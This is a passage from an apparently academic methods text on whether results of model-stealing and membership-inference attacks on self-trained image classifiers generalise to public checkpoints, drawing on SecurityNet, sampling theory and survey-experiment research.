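An average over public models also depends on whether each model counts once or in proportion to its use. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, found that 249 of 714,018 models accounted for 80% of all downloads. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an attack scores 0.9 on each of these 249 models and 0.3 on each of the rest. If every model counts once, the average is

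(249 × 0.9 + 713,769 × 0.3) / 714,018 ≈ 0.30.

If every download counts once, it is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78.

Counting models equally or weighting them by downloads affects some claims but not others. The attack scores above 0.5 on only 0.035% of models, but those models receive 80% of downloads. With either method, the worst-case score is 0.9 and the attack can clearly succeed.

Counting each model equally shows how often a randomly chosen repository is vulnerable. An average weighted by downloads is more relevant to the risk to users, but downloads are a poor measure of use. A company might download a model once and serve it to millions of people, and a script might download another model every hour and never run it.

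Longpre and colleagues, who had access to Hugging Face's internal records, tried to reduce this distortion. They counted at most one download of a model per user per day, and for some analyses they ignored downloads of models more than a year old. Old models attract many automatic downloads. For instance, the automated tests for vLLM, a program for running language models, download a small model called OPT-125M each time they run.

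Downloads look less concentrated when daily duplicates are removed. Longpre and colleagues took the 200 most downloaded models in each week from June 2020 to August 2025. These 2,875 different models received 49.6% of downloads, a smaller share than the 249 models above, even though the group is larger. The two studies cover different periods, but repeated automatic downloads probably explain part of the difference. In the invented example, the download-weighted average would fall from 0.78 to 0.60 if the vulnerable models received half of the downloads instead of 80%.

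Downloads are concentrated in the most popular models, but the rest still matter for some questions. About a million of the 1.88 million models on the platform had fewer than 200 downloads each, and together they received 2.4% of all downloads. One of them might be a model that a hospital fine-tuned on its patients' records. Its low download count would do little to protect those patients if an attacker needed only one copy.

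Popularity can also be measured by likes, but the resulting ranking differs from the one based on downloads. Wu and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.36 between likes and monthly downloads, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Researchers who test "popular models" should therefore say which measure they used.

### Comparing the sample with the population

Researchers in education rarely choose schools at random. *Stratified Sampling Using Cluster Analysis* (Tipton, 2014) cites a review of 273 social experiments, of which only 7 had selected their sites randomly. Most used convenience samples. *The role of sampling and recruitment in improving the policy relevance* (Tipton, 2020) covers 34 trials that the US government funded between 2011 and 2015. The researchers tended to recruit large school districts, and their samples were mostly a poor match for the populations relevant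 to policy. The sampled schools were most like other schools in their own districts.

A simple identity shows how much depends on the units outside the sample. If researchers test n of the N models in a population, then

population average = (n/N) × average of tested models + (1 − n/N) × average of untested models.

If researchers test five of 17,011 image classifiers, the tested share n/N is 0.03%, so the result for the population depends almost entirely on the untested models. Self-trained models usually don't count towards that result directly, because researchers don't publish them and they therefore fall outside the population. Degtiar and Rose (2023) use "generalizability" when the study population is a subset of the target population, and "transportability" when it lies at least partly outside the target, as self-trained models do here. In both cases, researchers have to predict the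 result for the untested models from what they know about the tested ones, so they need to know how similar the two groups are.

Tipton and Olsen recommend comparing them on one property at a time with the standardised difference, which is

(sample mean − population mean) / population standard deviation.

In their example, 17.7% of students in the average school in the population speak a language other than English at home, compared with 12.0% in the average school in the sample. The standard deviation between schools is 11.5 points, so the standardised difference is −0.50. They treat differences beyond 0.25 in either direction as a warning. Dividing by the standard deviation puts all properties on one scale, so researchers can compare a gap in accuracy with a gap in the number of parameters.

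To summarise several properties at once, Tipton (2014), in *How Generalizable Is Your Experiment?*, introduced the generalizability index. It measures how similar the sample and the population are in their distribution of properties. When the models fall into a few kinds, the index is the sum over all kinds of

√(share of the sample × share of the population).

If the sample and the population have the same mix of kinds, each term equals the share of that kind and the sum is 1. If they have no kinds in common, every term is 0.

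Suppose that one of five self-trained models overfits little and the other four overfit heavily, whereas among public checkpoints 90% overfit little and 10% heavily. These proportions are invented. The index is

√(0.2 × 0.9) + √(0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.42 + 0.28 ≈ 0.71.

Tipton and Olsen suggest that researchers can use the sample's average as it stands if the value is above about 0.90, because the sample is then roughly as similar to the population as a random sample of the same size would be. Between 0.50 and 0.90, they suggest adjusting for the differences. Below 0.50, they consider the sample and the population so different that an estimate for the whole population requires extrapolation. The invented sample falls in the middle range, so its unadjusted average would be misleading, but an adjustment might work.

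The upper limit is only a rule of thumb. Tipton and Olsen give 0.90 for a comparison of 40 schools on 20 properties, and 0.97 for 120 schools, because larger random samples resemble the population more closely. The rule means little for only five models, but in this simple case researchers can calculate directly how unlikely the sample is. If they drew five models at random from the invented population, they would get four or more heavily overfitted ones about once in 2,000 attempts.

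Tipton and Olsen also suggest expressing the index as a percentage, so that 0.71 becomes "71 percent similar". This can make two mixes seem more alike than they are. In the invented example, the mixes share only 30% of their composition (20% lightly overfitted models and 10% heavily overfitted ones). The standardised difference in the share of heavily overfitted models is (0.8 − 0.1) / 0.3, or 2.3, which is more than nine times the warning level. Researchers should therefore report the individual differences as well as the index.

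The index can also be high when the sample lacks a whole kind of model. If all five self-trained models overfit little, the index is √(1 × 0.9), or about 0.95, even though the sample has none of the heavily overfitted models that make up a tenth of the population. The sample average might still be close to the population average, but if heavily overfitted models are the most vulnerable, the researchers would miss the worst case.

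Listing every combination of properties is impractical when there are many, so Tipton's method estimates each unit's probability of being in the sample, given its properties, and compares the distribution of these probabilities in the sample and the population. The resulting index depends on which properties the researchers include, and they could obtain a value close to 1 by comparing models only on properties unrelated to the attack. Tipton and Olsen recommend treating the index as an upper limit on the similarity in unmeasured properties.

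Missing data also makes the index uncertain. Many self-trained samples consist entirely of convolutional networks. Suppose we compare one with the 2,200 vision models that Falk and colleagues downloaded. If none of the models with uninformative names are convolutional, convolutional networks make up 21.8% of the population and the index is √0.218, or 0.47. If all of them are, the share rises to 53.2% and the index to 0.73. The sample could therefore be too different from the population for any estimate, or it could need only adjustment, depending on the unrecorded architectures of these models.

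When the similarity is low, researchers can narrow the claim. A trial of a reading programme called Open Court had an index of 0.61 for the schools that typically buy the programme. Tipton and colleagues tried different restrictions on the population and found one that raised the index to 0.87 but excluded 71% of the schools. The result then applied to schools in smaller districts with lower incomes and without large Hispanic student populations. This claim is less impressive, but a head teacher can check whether it covers their school. The owner of a public checkpoint could likewise check a claim limited to, say, convolutional image classifiers with an overfitting level below ten percentage points.

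### SecurityNet

Zhang and colleagues' SecurityNet, a collection of 910 image classifiers, allows this kind of comparison with real models. They first looked for image datasets on Kaggle and on Papers with Code, a website that links research papers to their code and data. They then searched for public models trained on those datasets, starting with established software libraries such as torchvision. They also looked for models from papers at ten leading conferences on security, machine learning and computer vision over the previous four years. They checked every paper from the security conferences by hand and searched GitHub for the other conferences.

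Zhang and colleagues left out duplicates, files that didn't load and models with extremely low accuracy. They also excluded backdoored models that other researchers had published, because they wanted to test whether detectors raise false alarms. The remaining 910 models cover 42 datasets and 220 architectures.

Zhang and colleagues divided the collection into 245 security models, which come from security and privacy research, and 665 benchmark models, which are the rest. Most of the security models come from work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. They found no public models from papers on model stealing or membership inference, so the security models can't represent the self-trained targets in those two fields.

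For those targets, Zhang and colleagues had to rely on the accuracy the papers reported. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, the models in well-known attack papers had an average test accuracy of 69.0%, compared with 78.5% for the benchmark models in SecurityNet. Two more recent papers reported CIFAR-10 models with 77% and 79% accuracy, and one of them also used a CIFAR-100 model with only 20% accuracy.

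The CIFAR-100 models in the attack papers were on average 9.5 points less accurate than public checkpoints. How unusual this makes them depends on how much accuracy varies among public checkpoints. If the standard deviation is 5 points, the standardised difference is −1.9, and the typical attack target would be less accurate than nearly all public models. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the difference is about −0.5, and such targets would be fairly common.

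Zhang and colleagues attribute the low accuracy of security models to a lack of tuning, which is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. Researchers who set aside data for shadow models have less left to train the target. Many published security models also come from work on resisting adversarial examples, and training a model to resist them usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. The cause matters for fixing the problem, because better tuning wouldn't make up for missing training data.

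Lower accuracy also doesn't imply more overfitting. Zhang and colleagues compared security models with benchmark models of similar architecture. The two groups overfitted by similar amounts on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the security models generally overfitted less on CIFAR-100. The invented proportions in the previous example therefore don't describe SecurityNet. A sample can differ from the population in one property and match it in another, and which difference matters depends on the attack. In the SecurityNet experiments, accuracy was related to how well model stealing worked, and overfitting to how well membership inference worked.

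SecurityNet is itself a convenience sample. Zhang and colleagues gathered the models they could find and use, without sampling from a defined population. They favoured models from well-known libraries, whose developers aim for the highest accuracy they can get, and they removed very inaccurate models, which raised the average accuracy further. They had good reason to prefer reputable sources, because they needed models with a known split between training and test data. But SecurityNet therefore over-represents well-documented models, and poorly documented ones may have been trained with less care.

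The search also shaped the proportions within the collection. Security models make up 27% of SecurityNet because Zhang and colleagues looked for them specifically, and such models are presumably much rarer among the models people download. An average over all 910 models would therefore not estimate anything of interest. Averages for the 665 benchmark models are more useful, although this group ranges from official library releases to entries in Kaggle competitions.

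SecurityNet is also limited in time and task. Zhang and colleagues published it in 2023, and its newest type of network dates from 2022. It contains only image classifiers, whereas the most common task on Hugging Face is text generation. Image classifiers made up about 1% of the models there in 2025, based on counts by Falk and colleagues and by Laufer and colleagues. If we compare models only by task, SecurityNet's generalizability index for all public models is √(1 × 0.01), or 0.1, which is far too low for an adjustment to help.

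SecurityNet is much more representative of a narrower population, such as well-documented image classifiers published before 2024, and it is far more varied than the handful of models in a typical attack paper. Image classifiers also matter more than one would expect from their 1% share. When Laufer and colleagues collected their data, the most downloaded model on Hugging Face detected explicit images.

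## The conditions under which a result transfers

The generalizability index measures how closely the mix of models in a sample matches the mix in the population. It doesn't measure the error in the sample's average, which also depends on how much the attack's success varies across models. If the attack works equally well on every model, even a badly matched sample gives the right average, but if its success varies greatly, a well-matched sample can still give a misleading average. To calculate the error, researchers need to know both mixes and the attack's effect on each kind of model.

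### The gap between the sample and the population

Suppose researchers sort models into kinds, so that each model belongs to exactly one. For each kind, let s be its share of the sample, p its share of the population and e the average effect on models of that kind. Then

sample average = sum of s × e,

population average = sum of p × e.

Let w be the ratio p / s. A kind that the sample over-represents has a w below 1, and a kind that it under-represents has a w above 1. Because p = s × w, subtracting the first average from the second gives

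population average − sample average = sum of s × (w − 1) × e.

The average of w over the sample is exactly 1, because the sum of s × w is the sum of all population shares. The right-hand side is therefore the covariance of w and e over the sampled models. A covariance equals a correlation times two standard deviations (SD), so

gap = correlation(w, e) × SD(w) × SD(e).

Huang (2022), in *Sensitivity Analysis in the Generalization of Experimental Results*, derives the same three factors for the error in an experiment's average effect.

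The formula relies on two assumptions. The first is overlap, which means that every kind in the population must also occur in the sample. Otherwise s is zero and w is undefined. The second is that the effect on a given kind is the same in the sample as in the population. If the kinds are levels of overfitting, a lightly overfitted laboratory model must be as vulnerable, on average, as a lightly overfitted public checkpoint.

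In the previous section's invented example, most self-trained models overfit heavily and most public checkpoints did not. Suppose that a membership inference attack has an AUC of 0.55 on lightly overfitted models and 0.80 on heavily overfitted ones:

| Overfitting | Sample share | Population share | w | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 90% | 4.5 | 0.55 |
| High | 80% | 10% | 0.125 | 0.80 |

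The sample average is 0.75 and the population average is 0.575, so the gap is −0.175. The formula gives the same answer. Over the sample, the standard deviations are 1.75 for w and 0.10 for the AUC. The correlation is −1 because there are only two kinds, and the one with the higher w has the lower AUC. With more kinds, the correlation usually lies between −1 and 1.

Because a correlation always lies between −1 and 1, the gap is never larger than the product of the two standard deviations. If the AUC had a standard deviation of only 0.01 in this sample, the gap could be at most 0.0175, even though the two mixes are very different.

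When effects vary a lot, even a minor imbalance between sample and population can cause significant bias, as *Sensitivity Analysis when Generalizing Causal Effects from Multiple Studies* (2025) points out. Suppose that 20% of the models in the sample are heavily overfitted, compared with 10% in the population, and that the attack's AUC is 1.0 on those models and 0.55 on lightly overfitted ones. The generalizability index is 0.99, which looks excellent. But the average AUC is 0.64 in the sample and 0.595 in the population, so the sample overstates the attack's advantage over guessing by almost half.

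### Four conditions

A product is zero if any of its factors is zero. The formula therefore gives three conditions, each of which is enough for the two averages to agree:

- The effect does not vary between kinds of model.
- The sample has the same mix of kinds as the population.
- The effect varies, but not in a way related to which kinds the sample over-represents.

If none of these holds, there is a fourth option, which is to measure the effect modifiers and adjust the average.

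If the effect is the same on every model, it doesn't matter which models researchers test. One of the two grounds on which Henrich and colleagues would accept a narrow sample is a weaker form of this condition, that the phenomenon varies little.

A large random sample has roughly the same mix of properties as the population, including properties that nobody has measured. It also has roughly the same spread of effects. If 10% of public checkpoints are highly vulnerable, about 10% of the sample will be too, so the sample can support claims about the share of models above a threshold as well as the average.

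Variation in AUC can be unrelated to selection. Suppose that the AUC in the example depends on architecture instead of overfitting. It is 0.55 on convolutional networks and 0.80 on transformers, and each level of overfitting has equal numbers of the two. The sample still has far too many heavily overfitted models, and w still has a standard deviation of 1.75. But the average AUC is 0.675 at both levels of overfitting, so it is also 0.675 in the sample and the population.

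This condition guarantees only that the average transfers. Suppose that three kinds of model have AUCs of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Each kind makes up a third of the sample, but in the population the shares are 45%, 10% and 45%. The average AUC is 0.7 in both, and w and the AUC are uncorrelated. But 45% of the population has an AUC of 0.9, compared with 33% of the sample.

To adjust a result, researchers estimate the effect on each kind of model separately and combine the estimates in the population's proportions. In the overfitting example, this gives 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.575, which is correct. Researchers need to know the overfitting level of each model they tested and how common each level is among public checkpoints. They also need enough models of each kind. If the sample has five models, the 0.55 comes from only one of them, and that model gets 90% of the weight.

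Researchers rarely know all the modifiers. Huang's example is a trial of an American job-training programme at 16 sites. In Omaha, access to the programme raised women's earnings by about $1,100. Adjusting for age, education, previous earnings and other recorded differences between these women and those at the other 15 sites raised the estimate to $1,360. The original evaluators thought motivation might also matter, but nobody had recorded it. But more motivated women may also have had more education and higher previous earnings, in which case adjusting for these partly adjusts for motivation. Similarly, researchers who can't determine how much a public checkpoint overfits could adjust for its dataset and architecture, which would help to the extent that overfitting depends on them.

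Huang notes that adjusting for some of the relevant differences is usually better than adjusting for none. But when two differences offset each other, adjusting for only one can make the estimate worse. Suppose the average AUC in the sample is 0.75. On public checkpoints, lower overfitting reduces this average by 0.175, and a larger number of classes raises it by 0.10. If the two shifts add up, the true average for public checkpoints is 0.675. The unadjusted estimate of 0.75 is too high by 0.075, while an estimate adjusted only for overfitting, 0.575, is too low by 0.10.

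### When the sample lacks a kind of model

If the sample has no models of some kind, no reweighting can include them, because there is nothing to count more heavily. Huang (2024), in *Overlap Violations in External Validity*, shows that the resulting error has a simple form. Let q be the share of the population that belongs to kinds missing from the sample. Even if researchers estimate the effect on the rest of the population perfectly, their result differs from the true average by

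population average − average of covered kinds = q × (average of missing kinds − average of covered kinds).

If the sample in the overfitting example contained only heavily overfitted models, the estimated AUC would be 0.80. Lightly overfitted models make up 90% of the population and their AUC is 0.25 lower, so the population average would differ from the estimate by 0.9 × (−0.25) = −0.225. If the sample contained only lightly overfitted models, the estimate would be 0.55 and the difference only 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. Overlap fails in both cases, but the error is nine times as large in the first.

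Collecting more data about the units already in the sample doesn't solve the problem. Huang's example is an experiment in Northern Uganda that gave cash grants to young adults who had applied for them. Two years later, those who received a grant had done 337 more hours of vocational training than those who didn't. Adjusting for age, gender, education and possessions to match the rest of Northern Uganda reduced the estimate to 207 hours. But everyone in the experiment had the initiative to apply, and every application had passed a screening. Even a perfect measure of initiative wouldn't show how the grant affects people with very little of it, since none of them took part.

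Huang also calculates how serious the failure of overlap would have to be to change the conclusion. The estimated effect on training would fall to zero if 37% of the population were missing from the experiment and membership of that group explained 37% of the variation in the effect. For cash earnings, 18% for both would be enough, so that result is more fragile.

Huang points out that variation within a sample is at best a lower limit on variation in the population. Low variation within a sample can therefore give false reassurance, as it could among the similar students in Many Labs 2.

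Henrich and colleagues' other ground for generalising is that the sample lies near the centre of the population. Unlike the four conditions, this can give the right average even without overlap. Suppose the AUC is 0.5 for a model that doesn't overfit and rises by 0.01 with each percentage point of gap between training and test accuracy. Lightly overfitted models with a gap of 5 points and heavily overfitted ones with a gap of 30 then have the same AUCs as before, 0.55 and 0.80. The population's average gap is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 30 = 7.5 points. A sample in which every model has a gap of 7.5 points would have an AUC of 0.575, the correct population average, although no model in the population has that gap.

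A sample near the centre can't show the spread, and its average is correct here only because the AUC rises in a straight line. If the AUC instead climbed steeply just above 5 points and reached 0.80 by 7, every model in this sample would score 0.80, and the average would be as wrong as that of a sample of only heavily overfitted models.

### Survey experiments on convenience samples

Whether researchers can rely on low variation depends on how often effects are uniform. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018) investigated this in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, using 27 survey experiments. In a typical experiment, some respondents read a message or an argument, and researchers compare their opinions with those of other respondents to measure its effect. Each experiment was first run on a nationally representative American sample, then replicated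 with the same materials on Mechanical Turk, whose workers choose which surveys to take.

Earlier research had found similar average effects in such pairs, and Coppock and colleagues wanted to know why. People might all respond alike, or their responses might differ in ways unrelated to who works on Mechanical Turk. The distinction matters for predicting whether the next experiment will generalise. If people respond alike, another convenience sample should work just as well, but if the variation merely happened to be unrelated to selection, a different kind of sample might fail.

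They divided respondents by age, education, gender, race, ideology and party, which gave 16 overlapping subgroups, and estimated the effect in each. Not every experiment had recorded every attribute, so they could make only 393 comparisons between the two versions. The effects differed significantly in 59 of these, or 15%. The two effects were never both significant and in opposite directions.

Chance alone would produce about 20 significant differences in 393 comparisons, so some of the 59 are probably real. The comparisons aren't independent, though, because the same person belongs to several subgroups. For each subgroup, Coppock and colleagues also fitted a line relating the original effects to the replicated ones across experiments, allowing for measurement error in both. A slope of 1 would mean perfect agreement. The slopes ranged from 0.71 to 1.01, so an experiment with a large effect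 on women in the national sample, for example, usually had a large effect on women on Mechanical Turk too.

This agreement fits both explanations. To tell them apart, Coppock and colleagues compared subgroups within each experiment. If a message really persuades older people more than younger people, older people should show the larger effect in both versions. If everyone responds alike, subgroup differences are mostly noise, and the subgroup with the largest effect in one version won't tend to have the largest in the other.

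The results mostly fitted the second pattern. Within experiments, subgroup effects in the two versions were largely uncorrelated, and most were close to the experiment's overall average. The fitted slopes ranged from −57.93 to 4.74. Such extreme values make little sense as descriptions of how people respond, but they are expected when a line is fitted to points that barely vary. Coppock and colleagues concluded that the averages agreed mainly because the effects varied little.

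The paper reports 101,745 survey responses, but according to *Errata On Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018)*, this total counts everyone in each survey wave once for every experiment the wave included. The analyses used 69,599 observations. The correction changes none of the estimates.

Coppock and colleagues also note that all respondents were Americans taking part online, and that attributes were measured crudely, with everyone classed as white or nonwhite, for example. Many subgroups were small, and they expect that larger samples would reveal differences in how effects vary, but that these differences would not be large. They warn against concluding that any convenience sample will do for any treatment.

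People could also vary in ways that none of these attributes capture. *Generalizing from Survey Experiments Conducted on Mechanical Turk* (Coppock, 2018) used a test that doesn't need attributes. If a treatment shifts everyone's answer by the same amount, the distributions of treated and untreated answers differ only in their averages, so the test looks for differences in shape. It found significant variation in 1 of 40 comparisons in the original experiments and in 8 of 40 in the Mechanical Turk replications, most of which had larger samples.

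The experiments typically moved opinions by around 0.2. With 500 people per group, the test would miss variation with a standard deviation of 0.1 on the same scale, half the typical effect, about 40% of the time. Its results are therefore consistent with modest variation as well as with none.

### Variation between populations and between study designs

The gap formula covers only differences in units, one of the four dimensions of external validity. Coppock and colleagues held the other three constant, so their results don't show what happens when researchers test the same idea in a different way.

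Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, compared the sources of variation using 86 sets of published results. In each set, only one thing varied: the population, the study design or the statistical analysis. They measured the variation by the factor

H = √((σ² + τ²) / σ²),

where σ is the typical sampling error of one result and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects. If H is 1, the results differ only by chance. If H is 2, a single result is twice as uncertain, as a guide to the average effect across populations, designs or analyses, as its standard error suggests.

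| What varied | Sets of results | Median H |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 70 | 1.08 |
| Study design | 11 | 3.36 |
| Analysis | 5 | 4.08 |

H depends on study size as well as on variation, because larger studies have a smaller σ. Comparing τ directly avoids this problem where the effects are on the same scale. The median τ was 0.06 for populations, based on the 46 sets that used this scale, and 0.23 for designs, so design still caused about four times as much variation.

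*Competition and moral behavior* shows how to isolate the effect of study design. It collected 45 experimental designs for testing whether competition affects moral behaviour, and randomly assigned participants from one population to these designs. Any variation in results beyond sampling error then had to come from the designs or the analysis. That variation remained large when all 45 were analysed in the same way.

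The low figure for populations offers limited reassurance. It shares the weaknesses of Many Labs 2, which supplied some of the data: most samples were Western university students, and many of the effects were close to zero everywhere. The figure for design comes from only two papers, and the figure for analysis from only three. Holzmeister and colleagues suggest that population differences might be larger in other settings.

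In research on attacks, the experimental design includes the attacker's data and training procedure, so the effect of changing either can be mistaken for a difference between models. Querying a model doesn't change its weights, so researchers can run every version of an attack on the same models and measure the effect of the design separately. This is harder for psychologists, because a person who has taken part in one version of an experiment may respond differently to the next.

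### Attack scores and rankings of attacks

The survey experiments give little reason to expect attack scores to transfer, because they measured differences between conditions, which can transfer even when levels don't. For instance, workers on Mechanical Turk are more liberal than other Americans, but this doesn't bias the measured effect of a message that shifts everyone's opinion by the same amount.

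Snowberg and Yariv (2021), in *Testing the Waters*, found something similar when they compared university students with a more representative sample of Americans and with workers on Mechanical Turk. The levels of some behaviours differed. Students, for example, came closer to the economists' ideal of a rational decision-maker. But the correlations between behaviours were similar in all the samples. In the American Economic Association article *AEA's Beyond the lab* (2021), Snowberg gives the example of discounting, which is how much less people value a reward because it comes later. Students discount less than other people, which matters for a policy that depends on the actual rate but not for one that depends only on people discounting at all.

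Snowberg and Yariv add that student behaviour can serve as a bound on behaviour in other groups. A biased attack score might also serve as a bound. If an attack gets stronger with overfitting, and self-trained models overfit more than public checkpoints but are otherwise similar, the attack's average score on self-trained models is an upper limit on its average score on public checkpoints.

An attack score is a level, like a discount rate. Subtracting 0.5 from an AUC turns it into an advantage over guessing, but this doesn't help it transfer. In the overfitting example, the advantage is 0.05 on lightly overfitted models and 0.30 on heavily overfitted ones, so it varies as much as the AUC did. Subtraction removes variation only if the subtracted quantity varies across models in a similar way, as the score of a second attack on the same model may.

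The gap formula also works for the difference between two attacks, with e standing for one attack's AUC minus the other's. Suppose that researchers compare the attack in the overfitting example with two invented rivals:

| | Original attack | Rival 1 | Rival 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low overfitting | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| High overfitting | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Sample average | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
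| Population average | 0.575 | 0.545 | 0.61 |

The original attack beats rival 1 by 0.03 on both kinds of model, so its lead is 0.03 in both the sample and the population, although both attacks score 0.175 lower in the population. The original attack leads rival 2 by 0.07 in the sample but trails it by 0.035 in the population, because it is better only on heavily overfitted models, which are rare in the population.

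A ranking can transfer even if the size of the lead varies. If one attack is better than another on every kind of model in the population, it has the higher average in any mix of them. Researchers can check whether the same attack is better on every kind of model in their sample by reporting results for each kind as well as the average, but they can't check this for kinds missing from the sample.

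A new attack's lead over older ones will often shrink on public models, even when the ranking stays the same. If a model's outputs are nearly the same for training data as for other data, every membership inference attack that uses them has an AUC close to 0.5, so the best can't be far ahead of the worst. A new method that improves the AUC by 0.10 on heavily overfitted models may barely improve it on public ones.

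Evidence from real models suggests that scores vary widely. Zhang and colleagues ran a membership inference attack based on a model's confidence in its answers on public checkpoints trained on several datasets. The average AUC was about 0.565 on models trained on CIFAR-10 or on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. On models trained to distinguish 200 bird species, it was above 0.8 in almost every case. Researchers therefore can't cite low variation as a reason to apply this attack's score on one dataset to public image classifiers in general.

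Comparisons of methods can also fail to transfer. Image classifiers assign a probability to each class, and some membership inference attacks train a small network to recognise members from these probabilities. Earlier researchers had found that such an attack works equally well with all the probabilities or only the three highest. Zhang and colleagues found that on ImageNet models, which have 1,000 classes, using only the top three raised the AUC by 5.1% on average. The improvement was smaller on datasets with 100 or 200 classes. The number of classes therefore seems to affect how much the two versions differ, and researchers who tested only models with ten classes could not have discovered this.

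Another reversal is harder to interpret. In earlier work on model stealing, a larger surrogate network could improve the copy, but Zhang and colleagues found that it made the copy worse. But the earlier researchers started from networks pretrained on ImageNet in at least some experiments, while Zhang and colleagues describe training their standard surrogates for just 30 epochs (passes through the data). A large network that starts from scratch may need more training than that, so the attack's design, rather than the public models, could explain the reversal. Running both versions of the attack on the same public checkpoints would help settle the question.

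## Model stealing and membership inference on public image classifiers

Zhang and colleagues ran model stealing and membership inference attacks against the public checkpoints in SecurityNet and compared the results with earlier ones from self-trained models. They conclude that attacks can perform very differently on public models. Some results differed in the level of success, others in the trend across models or the ranking of methods. But their attacks also differed from earlier ones, so a changed result doesn't by itself show that the models were responsible. They presented the study in 2024, so its models are also older than those people download today.

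### How much accuracy the surrogates kept

For model stealing, Zhang and colleagues used 389 benchmark models trained on five image datasets. They queried each target model with half of its own training images, recorded the probability it gave to every class, and trained a ResNet-18 surrogate on these probabilities for 30 epochs. Attack accuracy and attack agreement had a correlation of 0.991 across the 389 models, so Zhang and colleagues mostly report accuracy.

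The table shows the surrogates' average accuracy divided by the targets' average accuracy, and the AUC of a membership inference attack on models trained on the same datasets.

| Dataset | Classes | Training images per class | Accuracy ratio | Membership AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10 | about 7,300 | 0.953 | about 0.565 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5,000 | 0.796 | about 0.565 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | about 1,300 | 0.496 | mostly below 0.6 |
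| CUB-200-2011 (birds) | 200 | about 30 | lower than ImageNet | mostly above 0.8 |

On ImageNet, the targets averaged 73.1% and the surrogates 36.3%. The level of success therefore varies too much between datasets for a result on one to hold for the others. Overlap also fails, because most papers on model stealing tested only small datasets with few classes, and reweighting CIFAR-10 results therefore cannot produce an estimate for ImageNet models.

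The datasets also rank in nearly opposite orders of vulnerability to the two attacks. Models trained on many images per class were easy to copy but revealed little about their training data, and the opposite was true of the bird models. Choosing targets that make one attack look too strong could therefore make the other look too weak.

Model-stealing results vary partly because of the attacker's data. An attacker with half of the training set has about 2,500 images per class on CIFAR-10 but only about 15 per species on the bird dataset. When Zhang and colleagues queried the targets with ImageNet pictures instead of training images, attack accuracy fell by 19.0% on CIFAR-10, 27.8% on SVHN and 41.7% on CIFAR-100. The targets were the same, so the attacker's data must account for these drops.

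The population at risk from model stealing is the models that companies offer only through a query interface. Public checkpoints stand in for these models, although nobody needs to steal a checkpoint that anyone can download. Public checkpoints may resemble commercial models more closely than self-trained models do, but they are still a convenience sample of that population.

### Weak surrogates

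At first sight, public CIFAR-10 models look much harder to steal than self-trained ones. In the experiment by Shafran and colleagues described earlier, an attacker with half of the training images got a surrogate that kept 96% of the target's accuracy. In SecurityNet, the attacker also had half of the training images, but the surrogates were only about 74% to 79% accurate, compared with about 92% to 97% for the targets.

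However, the surrogates themselves seem to be the main reason. In their re-evaluation of LiRA, Jebreel and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on about half of CIFAR-10, using the true labels, and reached 93.6% accuracy. They trained for up to 100 epochs, lowered the learning rate gradually and varied the images with random flips and crops. An attacker with 25,000 correctly labelled training images could probably do about as well, and would beat SecurityNet's surrogates by around 15 points without querying the target model.

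Pretraining also helps. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) stole CIFAR-10 models with a ResNet-18 that they had first trained on ImageNet. The surrogates reached 93% to 94% with 20,000 queries that returned only the predicted class. Zhang and colleagues cite pretraining as the reason earlier researchers had more success stealing bird models than they did.

Zhang and colleagues also trained their surrogates with a single set of settings, although they criticise other researchers for training targets that way. The lower success on CIFAR-10 therefore mostly reflects a difference in what external validity calls treatments, and it doesn't show that public models resist theft. Their figures are better read as a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve.

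Their most striking result came from attacking RegNetY-320, an ImageNet model with about 145 million parameters, where the surrogate reached only 25.6% accuracy. Self-trained samples contain hardly any comparable models. In their review of 47 papers, Oliynyk and colleagues found none that attacked EfficientNet, BigTransfer or a vision transformer, which are among the more advanced image networks. Because of this lack of overlap, earlier successes on small networks are weak evidence about RegNetY-320. But the average surrogate on ImageNet reached only 36.3% accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show that a better-trained surrogate would also fail on large models.

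### Target accuracy and the trend in model stealing

Within each dataset, more accurate targets tended to give less accurate surrogates. The correlation between target accuracy and attack accuracy was −0.603 on SVHN, −0.693 on CIFAR-10, −0.844 on ImageNet and −0.873 on CIFAR-100. On this point SecurityNet agrees with earlier research, which had also found a negative relationship. On most ImageNet models with more than 75% accuracy, attack accuracy stayed below 40%. The attack was also less effective on newer ImageNet designs, which tend to be more accurate.

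A correlation doesn't show how large a difference is. The CIFAR-10 surrogates varied by only about five points in total, so the correlation of −0.693 describes a small effect. On ImageNet, where target accuracies range from about 55% to 85%, the choice of target matters much more.

The security models trained on CIFAR-10 fall into two clusters. In the more accurate cluster, the correlation was −0.362, and in the less accurate one it was +0.998. The difference between −0.362 and the benchmark models' −0.693 may mean very little, because a narrow range of accuracies weakens a correlation. Suppose that attack accuracy changes by b points for each point of target accuracy, and that other influences add variation with standard deviation SD(other). The correlation is then

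b × SD(target accuracy) / √(b² × SD(target accuracy)² + SD(other)²).

With b = −0.5 and SD(other) = 1 point, the correlation is −0.89 if the targets' accuracies have a standard deviation of 4 points, but only −0.45 if it is 1 point. The slope is the same in both cases, so researchers who want to know whether a trend transfers should compare slopes instead of correlations.

The +0.998 reflects a different trend, not just a narrower range, because narrowing the range of a straight-line relationship doesn't change its sign. The labels that the surrogates learn from may explain the difference. A security model with 70% test accuracy and an overfitting level below ten points misclassifies at least 20% of its own training images. The attacker trains the surrogate on these wrong answers, so a more accurate target gives a better surrogate. Benchmark models classify nearly all of their training images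 correctly, so further gains in the target's accuracy can't improve the labels much, and how well the attack works depends on other differences between models.

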